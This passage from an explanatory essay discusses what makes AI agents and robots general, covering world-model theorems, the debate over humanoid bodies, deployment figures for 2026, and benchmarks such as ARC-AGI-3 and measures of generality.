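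For an outcome that happens only once in 1,000 tries, however, the error with 101 subgoals and the same failure rate could be nearly half a percentage point, more than four times the probability itself. An agent can therefore be good at many goals without knowing about unlikely accidents. An agent that pursues only immediate results needs no model at all, since Richens and colleagues proved that its choices may provide no information about the probabilities.

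In tests on agents in randomly generated environments with 20 states and five actions, every agent failed completely at some goals. This violates the theorem's assumption, but the recovered models were still accurate on average. The average error was roughly inversely proportional to the square root of the goal length the agents could handle. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (2026) extends the theorem to agents that see only part of their environment or act partly at random. It also shows that goals offering only two alternatives are enough.

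Richens and colleagues contrast their result with Brooks's view that the world is its own best model. Brooks's office robots don't contradict the theorem, because they had a few built-in behaviours and couldn't take on long sequences of goals. The theorem is also compatible with part of Brooks's view, because it shows that an examiner could reconstruct the environment from the agent's choices, but not that the agent stores a separate model or uses one to plan.

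The main consequence for someone building a general-purpose robot is that preparing it for many long tasks is at least as hard as learning how its surroundings work. Preparing it for changes in those surroundings is harder still, because adapting to a new environment requires knowledge of cause and effect that reaching new goals in a familiar one does not. Richens and colleagues show this by combining their theorem with an earlier one.

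### What still has to be chosen

An agent with unlimited memory could store the best policy for every possible reward, but a real one has to summarise each reward in a limited list of numbers. Some different rewards therefore get the same summary, and so the same policy. In *Tackling the Zero-Shot RL Loss Directly*, Ollivier (2025) proved that the best policy for rewards that share a summary is the best policy for their average, weighted by how likely each reward is.

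Suppose one possible owner gives a point when the window is open and takes one away when it is closed, and another does the opposite. If the two rewards share a summary and are equally likely, they cancel out, and the robot has no reason to touch the window. If the first is nine times as likely as the second, the robot should open it. The right preparation therefore depends on a *prior*, the probability of each reward that an owner might choose.

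Researchers can make the prior very broad. *Unsupervised Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning via Functional Reward Encodings* (2024) trains agents on a mixture of single goals, simple formulas and random neural networks. It avoids completely random rewards because, by the no-free-lunch theorem, they can't be compressed. Ollivier shows that successor features, a method closely related to forward-backward representations, implicitly rely on the assumption that rewards are random in this way, with the value of each state independent of all the others. But Ollivier points out that an agent can still learn useful summaries under this assumption, because the environment has its own structure. For example, if two rooms are at the end of the same corridor, the robot has to learn to use the corridor whichever room the owner prefers. So if the robot can learn a lot about its environment, its builder may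 need to know very little about the task.

A narrower prior can save effort. For the video game Ms. Pac-Man, Touati and Ollivier trained the backward network only on the player's position, which is enough if the eventual reward depends only on position. The recordings of people used to train Meta Motivo also act as a kind of prior, over movements instead of rewards. They make its walking look natural, but Tirinzoni and colleagues report that the model struggles with movements on the ground, which are very different from those in the recordings. It also can't handle objects or navigate, because it senses only its own body.

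The choice of what a world model records also limits the tasks it can prepare an agent for. *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (2026) notes that a model needs to capture only the properties relevant to its purpose. This is sensible engineering, but choosing those properties requires a rough idea of the purpose.

These results show that preparing an agent without a stated task is coherent. The builder can leave the task open until the agent is used, and in a small, fully explored environment the agent can be ready for every reward that can be defined in terms of its states. But the builder still has to choose the environment and what the agent records about it. When the environment is too large for the agent to prepare equally well for every reward, the builder also has to decide which rewards matter most, either explicitly or through the training method.

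## General-purpose robots and the jobs they are meant for

A builder can leave a robot's task open until someone uses it, but has to design the body long before then, because a software update can't lengthen an arm or give a hand a sense of touch. The roboticists Daniela Rus and Rodney Brooks both start from the body when they argue against building one machine for every job.

### General methods for making special machines

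In *Tesla Bot*, Koetsier asked Rus, who directs the Computer Science and Artificial Intelligence Laboratory at MIT, whether general-purpose robots were the next step. She replied that "the more you generalize, the less you optimize". In her view, a robot designed to do more tasks will do them less well, because some tasks conflict with one another.

The conflict is harder to avoid in a body than in a network. A network that can tell mugs from paper cups can learn a separate grip for each, but an arm has only one length and one weight. Motors strong enough to move a washing machine make the arm heavy enough to be dangerous to a child standing beside it.

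Rus still wants generality, but in the way people make robots. Her group develops software that designs, simulates and optimises a robot for a particular task. The result might be a chair, a door or a shirt that cools its wearer, and needn't look like a person or a box on wheels.

Rus has also spent decades on robots made of identical modules that rearrange themselves. In Amsterdam, her group built rectangular boats, about two metres by four. Each boat can carry passengers, and several can join to form a bridge or a platform for a flower market. An earlier idea was a couch that could turn into a robot dog. She says the algorithms for rearranging the modules work well, but even the smallest modules her group could build would have made the couch uncomfortable.

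Stuart Armstrong suggested that a general system might write specialised programs. Rus's method has the same structure but produces hardware. It suits a factory that will do one job for years, but it suits a household less well because a family has dozens of small jobs and would need a machine for each, or many very small modules.

### Hands and touch

In his September 2025 essay *Why Today's Humanoids Won't Learn Dexterity*, Rodney Brooks argues that people take a robot's human form as a promise of general ability. He quotes the head of Figure, who describes a choice between millions of types of robot and one humanoid that does millions of tasks. The humanoid is meant to take over a person's job without anyone having to change the workplace. Brooks points out that it must therefore be as good with its hands as a person, and says the makers agree.

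Brooks has a commercial interest here, since his current company makes wheeled warehouse robots and competes with humanoid makers for investment. But he also has long experience with humanoids. His research group began building one in 1992, and his previous company sold thousands that had arms but no legs.

The parallel-jaw gripper, two fingers that move together and apart, dates from the mid-1960s and is still the most common robot hand. One German company sells more than 1,000 varieties. Suction cups are also common, and shippers have adopted softer packages that the cups can grip more easily. According to Brooks, nobody has yet made jointed fingers strong and durable enough for real industrial work.

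Figure and Tesla hoped to solve the problem by learning from video. Tesla had workers wear rigs with five cameras while they folded T-shirts and picked things up. Brooks thinks this leaves out the most important data, which is touch. Speech recognition, image labelling and language models did learn from huge collections of examples, but engineers first put the examples into a form that kept what mattered. A speech system typically cuts the sound into frames of about 25 milliseconds and splits each frame into frequency bands. Telephone engineers had worked out much of this earlier, when they needed to know how far they could compress a voice before listeners could no longer make out the words. No such tradition exists for touch, because people have never had the technology to record what a hand feels, send it elsewhere and replay it.

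To show how much touch matters, Brooks describes two films from Roland Johansson's laboratory at Umeå University. In the first, a woman takes a match from a box and lights it in seven seconds. In the second, her fingertips are anaesthetised, and she needs about four times as long. She repeatedly fails to pick up a match and gives up on one that has fallen on the table, although she can still see everything and feel the forces in her muscles. A hand normally has about 17,000 sensitive pressure receptors in its hairless skin, including about 1,000 at the tip of each finger.

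Brooks's colleague Benjie Holson has listed the limits of teaching robots by steering them through a task. The person steering gets no sense of force at the robot's wrists, can do little more with the fingers than open and close them, feels nothing through them, and can place things only to within one to three centimetres. These limits matter little for folding towels, because a pinch grip is enough and a camera can show whether it has worked. Two of the three chores in Figure's household trial involved bedding or towels, so success at them is weak evidence that the robot could button a shirt or find the keys at the bottom of a bag.

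Readers of the essay raised some good objections. One mentioned a woman who was born without a sense of touch and holds down a job. Brooks replied that she works as a law clerk and that her dexterity falls well short of what factory work or nursing requires. Another reader pointed out that sceptics had once argued, similarly, that a machine with no experience of the world could never master language. Brooks concedes in the essay that the success of language models surprised him. Video may therefore contain enough indirect evidence about force, since it shows how far a sponge flattens. But it shows much less when a hand closes round a match, and nothing when the hand reaches into a bag.

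Some people do collect data on touch. Brooks praises a device from Pulkit Agrawal's group at MIT that holds a robot hand about ten centimetres from the wearer's own and makes it copy the wearer's movements. Sensors in the robot hand record contact, and the wearer feels some of the force at the joints. Vargas (2026), in *Home robots can already walk*, reports that the hands of 1X's home robot NEO can sense touch and control force, though the robot is not yet autonomous enough to do everyday chores reliably. Brooks's criticism therefore applies to training on video alone, as he says in reply to a reader who suggested other sensors.

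He also thinks many robots are learning the wrong thing, a rule that goes straight from the current sensor readings to the next movement. People seem to follow a plan, such as "find the edge, then lift", and use touch to adjust each step. If so, better sensors won't be enough unless robots can also learn such plans.

### Falling over

Brooks objects to legs because of their physics. A walking person is springy and stores energy in the tendons from one step to the next. A walking robot is stiff and keeps its balance with powerful motors, which put a lot of energy into the legs whenever it starts to tip. If the robot recovers, its feet push against the floor and get rid of the energy within a few hundred milliseconds. If it falls, its fast-moving metal legs swing freely and may hit anyone nearby.

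Small humanoids make full-sized ones look safer than they are. Doubling a robot's length, width and height increases its volume, and therefore its mass, eightfold. Brooks concludes that a robot twice the size needs at least eight times the energy to balance. If it falls, it releases sixteen times the energy, because eight times the mass drops twice as far. He advises people to stay at least three metres away from a full-sized walking robot.

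That distance would rule out most housework, as well as helping an old person out of bed. Brooks has noticed that many makers build lighter robots, but a light robot can't carry much or support someone who leans on it. This is Rus's trade-off again, between two jobs that a carer does every day. An emergency stop button doesn't solve the problem either, because cutting the power to a balancing robot may make it fall on the person who pressed the button.

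A commenter who seems to work for Agility Robotics, which makes a walking warehouse robot called Digit, replied that factories already separate dangerous robots from people. The commenter added that the company expected to have a robot fit to work beside people in industry within about two years. Separation makes a robot safe, but it weakens the argument for a human shape, because the owner can arrange a space without people to suit a simpler machine.

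### Brooks's predictions

In spring 2025, Brooks made two predictions about humanoid robots up to 1 January 2036 in *Five new technology predictions for the next decade*. He predicted that their "deployable dexterity will remain pathetic compared to human hands", and that walking humanoids will remain too unsafe to be close to people unless someone invents new kinds of mechanism. He kept both predictions in *Predictions Scorecard, 2026 January 01* (2026). The second is fairly easy to check, since safety regulators will either certify such robots or not. The first is harder to check because Brooks sets no threshold for "pathetic" and allows that dexterity may improve markedly and still be pathetic. In 2036, he and his critics could therefore agree about what robots can do but disagree about whether he was right.

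The scorecard also lists twelve reasons to doubt the makers' promises. Brooks wrote that the robots ran for minutes on a battery, couldn't recharge themselves and needed people to pick them up after a fall. He added that all the plans for putting them in homes relied on remote operators. Some of the list was too sweeping even then. The Unitree G1 that Li and colleagues controlled in 2025 got up by itself after they dragged it to the ground. Brooks also wrote that the robots had shown no practical work, but Digit moved more than 100,000 totes (plastic warehouse boxes) for the logistics company GXO in 2025, according to The Robot Report.

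He expects that over the next fifteen years robots will get wheels in place of feet, then one or three arms instead of two, with grippers or suction cups at the ends, and that people will still call them humanoids. He thinks each form will suit a particular kind of job. There are early signs of this. Le Fil Robotique's *UBTECH met en service la super usine intelligente de robots humanoïdes* (2026) reports that a factory the Chinese company UBTECH opened in September 2026 assembles wheeled robots as well as walking ones. Sellers (2026), in *Humanoid robots are starting real jobs*, reports that the research firm Gartner expects purpose-built wheeled robots to do better than humanoids in busy warehouses for now.

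### Why build a humanoid at all?

The usual defence is that people have built the world to fit human bodies. Stairs, door handles, worktops and screwdrivers are all designed for a certain height, reach and grip, so a robot with roughly human proportions can use them as they are. Figure also argues that a robot that sees and moves as people do can learn from recordings of people. The pretraining that made such a difference in Figure's thirty-home trial supports this, at least for the chores tested.

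The first argument is stronger for arms than for legs. A wheeled robot can go almost anywhere a wheelchair can, which includes most warehouses and hospitals but not the upper floors of most houses. People also alter their surroundings when a machine is worth the trouble, as they did when they plumbed their kitchens for dishwashers, which clean plates without hands.

Geordie Rose, a co-founder and former head of Sanctuary AI, offers a second defence in the company's *The Case for General-Purpose Robots Over Special-Purpose Robots*. Sanctuary AI sells general-purpose robots, so it has an interest in the conclusion. Rose concedes that a special-purpose machine will always be better at any one problem, but says the same was true of early computers, some of which only calculated the paths of bombs. General processors were worse at each calculation but prevailed because buyers wanted one machine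 for many uses. When Rose was twelve, his father brought home a computer to run spreadsheets, which didn't interest Rose, but it also ran a game called *Dungeons of Daggorath*.

The analogy holds for the economics. A family's laundry might occupy a folding machine for an hour a day and leave it idle for the other 23, when a general robot could do other work. Many chores are also too rare to justify a dedicated machine. Nobody will build a robot just to take down a household's curtains twice a year, but a general robot already in the house might do it.

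The comparison between general-purpose robots and computers is weaker on the engineering. A processor that is bad at a calculation can still do it slowly, because any general computer can run any program if it has enough time and memory. Extra time doesn't overcome a robot's physical limits in the same way. The version of Digit described by The Robot Report can carry about 16 kilograms, and it can't carry a 30-kilogram sack by taking twice as long. Somebody could split the sack into two loads, but not a 30-kilogram washing-machine drum. A robot with thick fingers needs new fingers before it can thread a needle, whereas a computer needs only a new program to become a word processor.

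Rose also recognises that a processor works in a world that engineers have made completely predictable, while a robot doesn't. The makers of a special-purpose robot can arrange its surroundings so that every car chassis arrives in the same place, but a general-purpose robot has to work in a kitchen that nobody has arranged for it. Rose says that earlier attempts at general-purpose robots failed for this reason, and thinks that human-like hands and human-like intelligence will overcome the problem. Sanctuary AI says that 98.6% of work needs more precise hands than conventional robots have. The company and Brooks at least agree that hands are important.

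Rus's distinction between a robot's body and its brain helps show where the analogy holds and where it fails. One control program can run in many machines, so the software can be general in roughly the way a processor is, but the bodies can still be specialised. A company could put the same program into a wheeled warehouse robot and a two-armed kitchen robot, which is close to what Brooks expects.

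### What a general robot has to maximise

A defender of general-purpose robots still has to say when one robot is better than another. Kaelbling and Lozano-Pérez (2025), in *Rationally Engineering Rational Robots*, want robots that can do anything a human can do, including housework, hospital work and disaster relief. They nevertheless begin with a specification. The engineer should find the policy π that makes this sum as large as possible:

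Σ V(π, w) × P(w), summed over every w in W

W is the set of worlds the robot might encounter. Each world w includes the state of the surroundings, the laws by which they change, and the robot's objective. P(w) is the probability of world w, and V(π, w) is how much we value the result of following policy π in that world.

The sum has the same form as Legg and Hutter's measure of universal intelligence, which gives simpler worlds more weight, but Kaelbling and Lozano-Pérez weight each world by how likely the robot is to end up there.

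Suppose a household's work is 50% dishes, 30% laundry and 20% fetching things. A specialist robot succeeds at 95% of dish jobs and can't do anything else, while a generalist succeeds at 60% of each kind of job. A restaurant kitchen is considering the same two robots, and 95% of its work is dishes.

| | Dishes | Laundry | Fetching | Score in the household | Score in the restaurant |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
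| Dishwashing specialist | 0.95 | 0 | 0 | 0.475 | about 0.90 |
| Generalist | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.6 |

The family should buy the generalist and the restaurant the specialist. The changeover comes when dishes make up about 63% of the work (0.6/0.95).

Changing the values can reverse the result, just as changing the probabilities can. Suppose a failed dish job breaks a plate the family cares about, so it counts as −1 instead of 0. The generalist's value for dishes falls to 0.6 − 0.4, or 0.2, and its total falls to 0.40. The specialist breaks far fewer plates, so its total drops only to 0.45, and it now scores higher in the household too.

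Three specialists, each scoring 0.95 at its own job, would have a total of 0.95, higher than either robot's. But the sum is for comparing policies for one robot and excludes price, so whether three machines are better than one depends on their cost and whether they fit in the kitchen.

This objective supplies most of what Majumdar says a claim of generality leaves out. W gives the family of tasks, P the distribution and V the scoring method. Kaelbling and Lozano-Pérez treat the remaining item, the budget, separately. They ask how much engineering and computing a design takes before delivery, how much training the robot needs afterwards to learn new abilities, and how efficiently it runs.

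In practice, nobody can write down P for every home. An engineer who collects demonstrations in tidy Californian living rooms has still chosen a distribution, and a robot trained on them may do badly in a crowded flat. Kaelbling and Lozano-Pérez therefore want robots to keep learning after delivery, so that one robot can adjust to owners with very different habits. The robot starts with a rough P that covers many households and narrows it to the household where it works.

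### The case for modules

Kaelbling and Lozano-Pérez describe a range of ways to find a good policy for a robot. At one end, people design as much as they can from what they know of physics and psychology. At the other end, which Kaelbling and Lozano-Pérez call evolution, people simulate all the worlds the robot might face and let a general-purpose learning algorithm find the policy. The two researchers doubt that evolution alone can produce a household robot.

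Their reason is that a robot can face so many combinations of circumstances. To slice a cucumber, it may have to take off a wrapper, find a knife and clear some pots off the chopping board. To put away a box of sugar, it may have to rearrange a shelf, and it must avoid leaving anything in front of the pantry door before opening it. Often it can't tell by looking which drawer has the knife in it or how heavy the box is. A single network would need an enormous amount of experience to learn the right response to every such situation in advance.

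One proposal is to divide the robot's software into modules that engineers can train separately. This can greatly reduce the number of training examples needed. Suppose a job varies in three ways, with ten kinds of object, ten kinds of container and ten kinds of obstacle. A learner that doesn't treat these separately may need examples of all 1,000 combinations, whereas three modules need examples of 30 cases in total. If a fourth source of variation also has ten kinds, the figures become 10,000 and 40.

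The modules also have to combine in new ways. A robot with controllers for grasping, moving and placing can string them together into plans that nobody taught it. If one module predicts whether the robot would hit the table and another predicts whether a sandwich would slide off a plate, a planner can look for a movement that avoids both. General facts, such as that eggs tend to break when dropped and milk is usually in the fridge, are useful in the same way. The robot works out what to do when the situation arises, so its makers don't have to solve every problem beforehand.

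Kaelbling and Lozano-Pérez acknowledge that planning takes longer than carrying out a ready-made response, though the robot can store its solutions to common problems. They also accept that learned policies substantially outperform more heavily engineered ones at walking and skilled handling, so they would use learning inside many of the modules. They present the design as one way to build a general robot and say there may be others.

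They note that driving divides neatly into choosing a route and steering to the next junction, but handling objects doesn't divide so well, because the weight of a box may determine which path the robot can take. This dependence makes the design harder. In the example with ten kinds each of object, container and obstacle, the saving shrinks if the right grip depends on the container and the obstacle.

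Results since their chapter appeared have also strengthened the case for learning with little built-in structure. They wrote in March 2025 that this approach had not produced broad behaviour outside games. A year later, Ai and colleagues had one general model that made coffee, built boxes and folded laundry about as well as specialists did. Those tasks are still only a small part of "anything a human can do", so it is still unclear how much structure a household robot needs.

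### Telling the robot what to do

In Kaelbling and Lozano-Pérez's sum, every world comes with an objective, which the robot has to find out. Agrawal considers conveying the objective the main obstacle to a robot butler, and the older ways of doing it are all laborious. An engineer can write a reward, but a robot that earns a point for every plate it washes may wash the same plate repeatedly. An owner can supply a picture of the tidy kitchen, but someone has to tidy it first. A person can also steer the robot through the job, which in the method Holson describes means repeating 10 to 30 seconds of activity hundreds of times.

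Robots that take spoken or written instructions remove much of this work. The owner says "put the shopping away", and the robot's model has already learned from a great deal of text and video that milk goes in the fridge. The owner only has to pick one job from the many that the model can recognise.

However, it leaves out that this family keeps its tomatoes on the windowsill and that the robot should leave the birthday card on the table alone. In Xu and Wu's experiment, the best model did much worse when the instruction gave only an intent, which shows how much robots still depend on people to spell things out. People also point, glance and gesture while they talk. Jain (2025), in a doctoral thesis at Carnegie Mellon University, observes that most robot policies rely on structured verbal goals and still images, which limits how people can specify a task.

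Some knowledge can't be put into words. Few people could say how hard they grip a wet glass, and they can't pass on that kind of skill without equipment that records it. Conveying such a task is therefore partly a hardware problem. Agrawal's claim that hardware matters less seems to contradict Brooks, but Brooks admires one such device, which came from Agrawal's own group.

### Humanoids at work in late 2026

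Makers shipped nearly 25,000 humanoid robots in the first half of 2026, compared with about 18,500 in all of 2025, according to figures from the research firm IDC that Sellers reports. IDC estimates that about 70% went to laboratories, schools, exhibitions and government centres that collect training data. The other 30% went into real work, up from about 16% the year before.

Other counts differ. Counterpoint Research's *Global humanoid robot shipments soar nearly 300 percent YoY in H1 2026* credits the Chinese maker Unitree with more than 7,000 robots and 31% of the market, which implies a total of about 22,600. TechNode's *Chinese makers accounted for more than 97% of global humanoid robot shipments* (2026) gives a total of about 19,100 and puts industrial and commercial uses at more than 70%, far above IDC's 30% for real work. Much of that gap may come from the categories, since analysts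 can class a robot that dances in a shopping centre as either a commercial use or an exhibit. Some robots may also stand idle after they are sold. Nexithon Technologies' *The Humanoid Deployment Ledger* (2026) reports that Alex Zhou, who founded the robotics company LinkerBot, estimates that only a few thousand humanoids are working.

The best-documented jobs are narrow. Agility calls Digit a general-purpose robot, but its main work is moving totes. At the manufacturer Schaeffler's sites, Digit moved about 25,000 totes with roughly 98% accuracy, or about 500 mistakes if Agility measures accuracy per tote. At BMW's plant in South Carolina, Figure's robots loaded more than 90,000 sheet-metal parts over 11 months before Figure retired the robots. Sellers notes that each of these deployments covers one task in one controlled area.

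A robot in such a job is like the generalist in the restaurant kitchen. Its owner pays for a body that could do many things but uses it for one, where a specialist has the advantage. The owner may still gain if the robot can move to another job next year, but there is little evidence so far of robots doing that. Crowe (2026) reports in *Agility Robotics reports $1.8M revenue ahead of humanoid SPAC* that Digit has worked more than 65,000 hours at nine customer sites, and that Agility had $1.8 million in sales and an operating loss of $140 million in 2025. A customer can rent a Digit for about $8,500 a month.

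GXO plans to put up to 1,000 of Apptronik's Apollo humanoids in its warehouses over four years if trials succeed, according to Robotics & Automation News' *GXO and Apptronik plan rollout of up to 1,000 humanoid robots* (2026). Gartner, however, predicts that fewer than 20 companies will have humanoids in production use in manufacturing or supply chains by 2028. Theme parks, shops and public venues accounted for most of the growth in the third quarter of 2026, according to Counterpoint figures reported by HumanoidMegaHub.

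Household work requires the widest range of abilities, and people still supply much of the intelligence for it. 1X sells its NEO robot for $20,000 or $499 a month. Mielnik's *Nagrali wideo o rękach robota. Twórcy 1X NEO mieli dobry powód* (2026) reported in July that the first robots would reach American homes at the end of the year and would initially need human operators, which raises doubts about privacy. In October, Компьютерра's *Гуманоиды наконец-то пришли в квартиры, но с одним неловким нюансом* (2026) reported that an operator in a virtual-reality headset controlled NEO. If an operator on $15 an hour spent an hour a day in each home, the wages would come to about $450 a month, nearly the whole subscription, so 1X has a strong reason to hand the work over to software.

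Remote operation is a useful test of the robot's body. When a skilled operator steers NEO through a chore, a human is making the decisions, so any remaining failures come from the hands, the sensors or the connection. If the operator can't take a wine glass out of the sink without breaking it, a better control program may not manage it either, unless it can use touch signals that the operator doesn't feel.

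## How generality is tested in AI models and robots

Examiners can test a robot's body by having a person control it, but to test the robot's own intelligence, or an AI model's, they have to choose tasks. That choice determines what kind of generality the score measures. Some examiners publish their tasks, some hide them, and some let volunteers make them up as they go along. In every case, the score covers a definite range of tasks, even if no one has described that range.

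### Chollet's measure

Chollet (2019), in *On the Measure of Intelligence*, argued that skill alone is poor evidence of intelligence, because developers can produce any level of skill with enough built-in knowledge or training data. If a person plays chess well, we can infer that they learn well in general, since nobody is born knowing chess. We can't infer this about Deep Blue, because its engineers built in its ability to play. Chollet concluded that skill at a task shows intelligence only if the task is to acquire skills across a broad range. He accepted measuring skill alone when that is all people want to know, so a laundry buying a towel-folding robot can count the towels it folds.

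His own measure is how efficiently a system acquires skill over a stated scope of tasks. In simplified form:

intelligence = average of (value × skill × difficulty) / (prior knowledge + experience), over the tasks in the scope

Value is the weight the examiner gives a task. Prior knowledge is the relevant information a system has before it starts, and experience is the relevant information it picks up during practice. Difficulty is how far the task goes beyond what worked during practice. If the test only repeats the practice, the difficulty is zero, so a system gets no credit for memorising the answers.

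Suppose two robots learn to iron trousers, a task with a difficulty of 0.5 and a value of 1, and both reach a skill of 0.8. The first has already ironed shirts for a year, which gives it prior knowledge of 0.6, and it needs experience of 0.2. It scores 0.4/0.8, or 0.5. The second has prior knowledge of only 0.1 and needs experience of 0.3, so it scores 0.4/0.4, or 1. The second robot practised more but scores twice as high because it started with much less prior knowledge.

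Like universal intelligence, Chollet's measure depends on the lengths of shortest programs, so nobody can calculate it exactly. The examiner must also choose the scope of tasks and the value assigned to each.

Chollet's practical test, the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus (ARC), consists of coloured-grid puzzles. Each puzzle gives a few examples of a rule, and the solver has to apply the rule to a new grid. Chollet tried to equalise prior knowledge by using only ideas close to those people are born with. Hidden puzzles limit prior exposure. According to *ARC Prize 2025* (2026), the organisers report the best scores only on unpublished sets of puzzles. For the second version, ARC-AGI-2, between two and ten members of the public tried each puzzle, and at least two of them solved each one in the final set.

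### Games without instructions

In March 2026, ARC Prize, the foundation that runs these tests, launched ARC-AGI-3, a collection of turn-based games on a grid. Players start out knowing which actions are available but not the rules or how to win. They have to explore, work out how the game behaves, guess the goal and plan a way to reach it.

The designers gave every game a goal, and the score depends on it. The players aren't told what the task is and have to work it out for themselves, so this can look like a test of intelligence without a specified task.

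The designers also limited the range of games. ARC Prize's *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3* explains that each human tester had one attempt at a game, with the same information as an AI system. The designers revised or dropped any game that proved too difficult, and at least two people beat each remaining game. The test allows a fair comparison between people and machines, but it can't measure how general people's intelligence is, because the designers chose tasks that people can do.

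The score depends on how many actions a player needs. The standard for each level is the median number of actions taken by those of the roughly 500 testers who completed it. People as a group can beat every game, but OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) estimates from play records that the average tester scored 48%.

Leading AI models scored under 1% when ARC-AGI-3 launched. ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* gives 0.43% for OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and 0.18% for Anthropic's Opus 4.7. By early September, GPT-6 Astra had scored 62.7% on ARC Prize's standard setup and 99.9% on an adapted one. In November, GPT-6.2 Astra became the first model to reach 100%, also on the adapted setup, according to TecStudio's *GPT-6.2 Astra faz 100% no ARC-AGI-3, mas usuários apontam falhas* (2026). The writer Zvi Mowshowitz's *Astra 6.2's Brain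 Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* (2026) quotes ARC Prize's figure of 70.3% for the same model on the standard setup. His *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka* (2026) gives 79% on that setup for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2.

### The same model with a different memory

In July, OpenAI had investigated the low scores of an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, and found the main reason for such gaps. The official setup threw away the model's private reasoning after every action, so at each move the model had to work out the game again from a record of past moves and some brief notes. Once the record passed 175,000 characters, the setup also dropped the oldest part.

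OpenAI ran the public games again with two changes. It kept the reasoning, and it replaced the cutting of long records with *compaction*, in which the model continues from a summary. The score rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and the model produced about a sixth as much text. OpenAI benefits from higher scores, but ARC Prize found an even bigger difference in its own tests of GPT-6 Astra. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives these results on hidden games for different amounts of reasoning:

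| Reasoning effort | Standard setup | Adapted setup |
|---|---|---|
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |

A test score measures a model together with its memory system. At the low setting, Astra played unfamiliar games poorly on the standard setup but almost perfectly with its usual memory. An examiner who tried only the standard setup at that setting would have thought the model was bad at such games. The gap is like the one between Otto and Notto, the two men with Alzheimer's disease in Barack and Jaegle's thought experiment, only one of whom has a notebook.

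The adapted setup is closer to the conditions human testers had, because people remember what they were thinking a move ago. But the standard setup is better for comparing models from different companies, because it gives them all the same simple interface. ARC Prize also believes a future AGI should manage without special help, and it now publishes both results. Fable's lead over GPT-6.2 Astra on the standard setup is therefore real, but it doesn't show which model would score higher if each had the memory its developer designed for it.

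In another setup, Astra could write and run programs. For a maze game with guards, it wrote a program to find routes, then one for the rules of combat and another to predict the guards' patrols. ARC Prize treats these results as the joint performance of the model and its tools, because the human testers had no such tools.

Resources also vary. Astra's 99.9% run cost $18,817, while ARC Prize paid its human testers about $12.78 for each game they attempted, before bonuses. *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (Frieder, 2026) describes a much cheaper system, which ran an open model offline on one graphics card for nine hours. It scored 75.56 on the public leaderboard of a contest with strict limits on hardware and time. The system kept files of confirmed rules, rejected guesses and reusable scripts, so it too relied on a form of external memory. *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026)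 reports that the winning team scored 72.56% in the contest's final ranking.

The Astra result is stronger in one respect than a high score usually is, because Astra needed little experience, in Chollet's terms. ARC Prize had expected even an AI system that could beat the games to need more exploration than a person. With the adapted setup, Astra used fewer actions than the human median on 96% of levels, and 51.7% fewer per level on average.

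The score doesn't account for prior knowledge, the other half of Chollet's denominator. Astra learned from an enormous amount of material before it saw any of these games, and 25 public games show developers what the hidden ones are like. The result is good evidence that Astra can quickly learn unfamiliar games of this type, but it can't show how much of that speed came from earlier training.

ARC Prize says that Astra's results on the games don't make it AGI, because the games have fixed rules and definite endings, unlike most of life. Gary Marcus, a longstanding critic of language models, agrees in *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra* (2026). He calls the system impressive but thinks the key question is how robustly it can model a new environment, and he expects many failures on open-ended tasks. These objections don't diminish what Astra did within the games, but concern how far the results extend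 to other tasks, which no test can settle from its own scores.

### How much a system can do, and how evenly

A robot that does the easier half of all chores can get the same average score as one that does a random half. In *On the Measure of a Model*, Dhar, Oldenburg and Søgaard (2025) argue that evaluators should look at how success changes with difficulty. They draw on a measure that José Hernández-Orallo and others introduced in 2021, which gives separate figures for how much a system can do and how evenly it does it.

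The examiner gives each task a difficulty and plots the system's success rate at each level. *Capability*, written Ψ, is the area under the curve. H is the average difficulty of the tasks at which the system succeeds, with every level of difficulty counting equally. The other two quantities follow from these:

spread = √(Ψ × (2H − Ψ))

generality = 1 / spread

If a system does everything up to some level and nothing above it, the average difficulty of its successes is half that level. Then 2H equals Ψ, the spread is zero and the generality is infinite, which is the maximum. Here are three robots facing chores with difficulties from 0 to 10:

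| Robot's results | Capability | Average difficulty of successes | Spread | Generality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All chores up to 5, none above | 5 | 2.5 | 0 | Infinite |
| Half the chores at every level | 5 | 5 | 5 | 0.2 |
| No chores up to 5, all above | 5 | 7.5 | About 7.1 | About 0.14 |

If the chores are spread evenly over the levels, all three robots have an average score of 50%, but only the first has limits its owner can predict. The measure also allows for a system that is fully general but not very capable, such as a robot that can do every very simple chore and nothing else. This distinction is useful because people often assume that a more general system must be more powerful.

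The result depends on how the examiner rates difficulty. Suppose every towel-folding chore rates below 5 and every washing-up chore above it. A robot that can only fold towels can then do every chore up to 5, so it scores as perfectly general. If the examiner rates some washing-up below 5, the same robot looks like a specialist. Moravec's paradox makes this a practical problem, since walking would rank near the bottom on a scale of human effort but might rank near the top on a scale of computing effort. An examiner who uses this measure to avoid choosing weights still has to choose a difficulty scale.

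Dhar and colleagues instead calculate the spread as the scatter of a system's successes around their average difficulty. Their version has a serious flaw. A robot that can do only chores of difficulty 9 to 10 scores about 30 times as high on generality as a robot that can do every chore from 0 to 10, because the first robot's successes are tightly bunched. The 2021 version correctly gives the higher score to the robot that can do every chore.

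### Do scores rise together?

The choice of tasks would matter less if scores on different tasks rose and fell together, because a model that did well on one list would then do well on others. People's scores do this to some extent. In 1904, the psychologist Charles Spearman reported that people who did well on one mental test tended to do well on others, and he proposed a general factor to explain it. Godfrey Thomson objected that the same pattern could appear without one if each test drew on many small abilities and the tests shared some of them.

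Dhar and colleagues compared language models' scores on the first two versions of ARC-AGI with their results on LMArena, a site where people choose the better of two models' answers. People did not always prefer the model with the higher ARC-AGI score. The models' ranking also varied between practical tests, such as answering questions and extracting information from text. Dhar and colleagues conclude that abstract puzzles are a poor guide to usefulness, and that evaluators should stop looking for an underlying intelligence and measure breadth directly.

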